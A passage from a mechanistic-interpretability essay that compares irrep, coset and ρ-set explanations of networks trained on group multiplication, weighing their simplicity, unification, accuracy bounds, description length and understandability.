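| Fit to the input tables of single neurons | Measured | All 100 networks | All 100 networks | All 100 networks, because the other two fits together imply it |
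| Completeness | Judgement, except the count of 55 | Leaves open how ReLU neurons multiply matrices | Leaves the output weights and bias mostly open | Covers every step in 55 of 100 networks |
| Simplicity: numbers needed for an ideal 25-neuron circuit | Calculated, but what to count is a judgement | 1,200 | 125 for the inputs; 3,000 output weights left open | 5 |
| Unification | Judgement | Covers all finite groups, including clocks | Needs suitable subgroups, which many clocks lack | Links the input and output tables; tested on three permutation groups |
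| New predictions | Judgement | The pattern in the logits, mostly confirmed | Effects of interventions, all confirmed, but clock networks react alike | Explains which irreps are common, but only after the fact |
| Average accuracy bound | Measured | No verifier | 0% | 50.4% |

The simplicity row compares how many numbers each account needs to describe the 25 neurons, which have 25 × 360 = 9,000 weights. The irrep account needs 48 numbers per neuron, 16 coefficients for each of its three tables. In the coset account, five values describe a neuron's two input tables, because each right value cancels a left one, but the 120 output weights are specified only as being lower on one coset. The ρ-set account needs five numbers for the whole circuit, the four coordinates of the shared vector *a* and the scale of the output weights. These counts leave out the group theory that the receiver must already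 know, and a trained network would also need corrections.

The first row can't distinguish between the accounts, although most of the early evidence came from it. Researchers' own judgements of completeness don't help much either. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse engineered their networks, and Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could completely characterise the circuits networks learn on this task. Both left open a step that the other standards expose. A receiver can't rebuild the neuron from "a combination of these matrix entries" or "lower on this coset", so neither description would meet the faithfulness condition of Gauderis and colleagues without further numbers.

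The ρ-set account is simpler and gives a better bound, but the irrep account has wider scope because it covers clocks and permutations with one procedure. The ρ-set account needs a separate circuit even for the sign, and Wu and colleagues only speculate about how it would extend to irreps with complex numbers. It does unify in another sense, because a neuron's two input tables determine its output table up to scale. This raises its score under the formula for co-explanation, but the range of groups covered is closer to what Hempel meant by a general law.

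A more precise explanation can also be accurate for fewer networks. The irrep and coset patterns are less specific, so they hold in all 100 networks. The full ρ-set account makes more specific claims, which were false for 45 of the networks.

Some of those failures would affect description length and the accuracy bound very differently. Suppose the explanation fails only in that *a* varies from neuron to neuron. A sender could list a separate *a* and output scale for each of the 25 neurons, which takes 125 numbers instead of 5 but is still far fewer than the 1,200 in the irrep account. But the varying *a* breaks the symmetry that the verifier relies on, so the bound can fall to zero.

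### Whether one score is enough

Several of these standards are the same standard in different notation. The quantity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use for being hard to vary is the negative of the combined length of the explanation and its corrections. Surprise accounting adds nearly the same two quantities. The total shows how good an explanation is, while being hard to vary means only that small edits can't improve it. A mediocre explanation can therefore be hard to vary if every better one is very different.

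A total in bits can also reward unification if it covers enough networks. Suppose a general theory takes 1,000 bits to state and shortens the explanation of each network by 500 bits. Including the theory adds 500 bits to the total for one network but saves 49,000 bits for 100 networks. Whether the total rewards generality therefore depends on which networks are included.

The choice of code affects the score just as much. If the receiver of the irrep account doesn't know the 4 × 4 irrep, the sender could transmit all 120 matrices, which have 1,920 entries and more than double the account's description length. Or the sender could transmit the matrices of two well-chosen permutations, which have only 32 entries and hardly change the length, and let the receiver multiply them to get the rest. A single score can therefore rank explanations of the same networks in the same code, but the ranking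 may change with the code. Accuracy and complexity also need to be reported separately so that readers can see what produced the total.

Fruitfulness is the hardest virtue to replace with a bit count, because a count made today can't include the results of experiments nobody has run, and a researcher who knows the data can adjust an explanation to fit it. The ρ-set account suggests one such experiment. A layer of, say, 60 neurons has room for a complete circuit for the first 4 × 4 irrep but not for the second, so networks of that size should seldom rely on the second alone. The irrep account gives no reason to expect such a threshold.

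### Whether people have to understand it

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, understandability is a virtue only if understandable explanations are more likely to be true. They do not list it as a virtue, although they describe a good explanation as one that helps the listener understand. In an appendix, they consider a related property, local decodability, which means that a reader can use one part of an explanation without working through all of it. A heavily compressed explanation may lack this property, so shortness and readability can conflict.

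Gauderis and colleagues include the human reader through interpretation complexity, but they concentrate on reducing the other term because it is easier to measure. They also note that standard complexity measures assume a receiver with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person. The five numbers that define an ideal ρ-set circuit are a very short message, but a reader needs a change of variables and some group theory to see from them why the network gets the right answer.

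How easy an account is to understand also depends on the reader. Someone who has never heard of an irrep can follow the coset account of a neuron that responds when the last object does not move to the front. A mathematician might find the irrep account clearer, because it reduces the task to multiplying matrices. Neither reader's preference is evidence about what the weights compute, and the accuracy bound would be the same for both readers. It makes more sense to treat understandability as a separate requirement, set by whoever needs the explanation. An automated verifier can use an unreadable explanation, but a researcher who wants to predict what the network would do with a different number of neurons must be able to reason with it.
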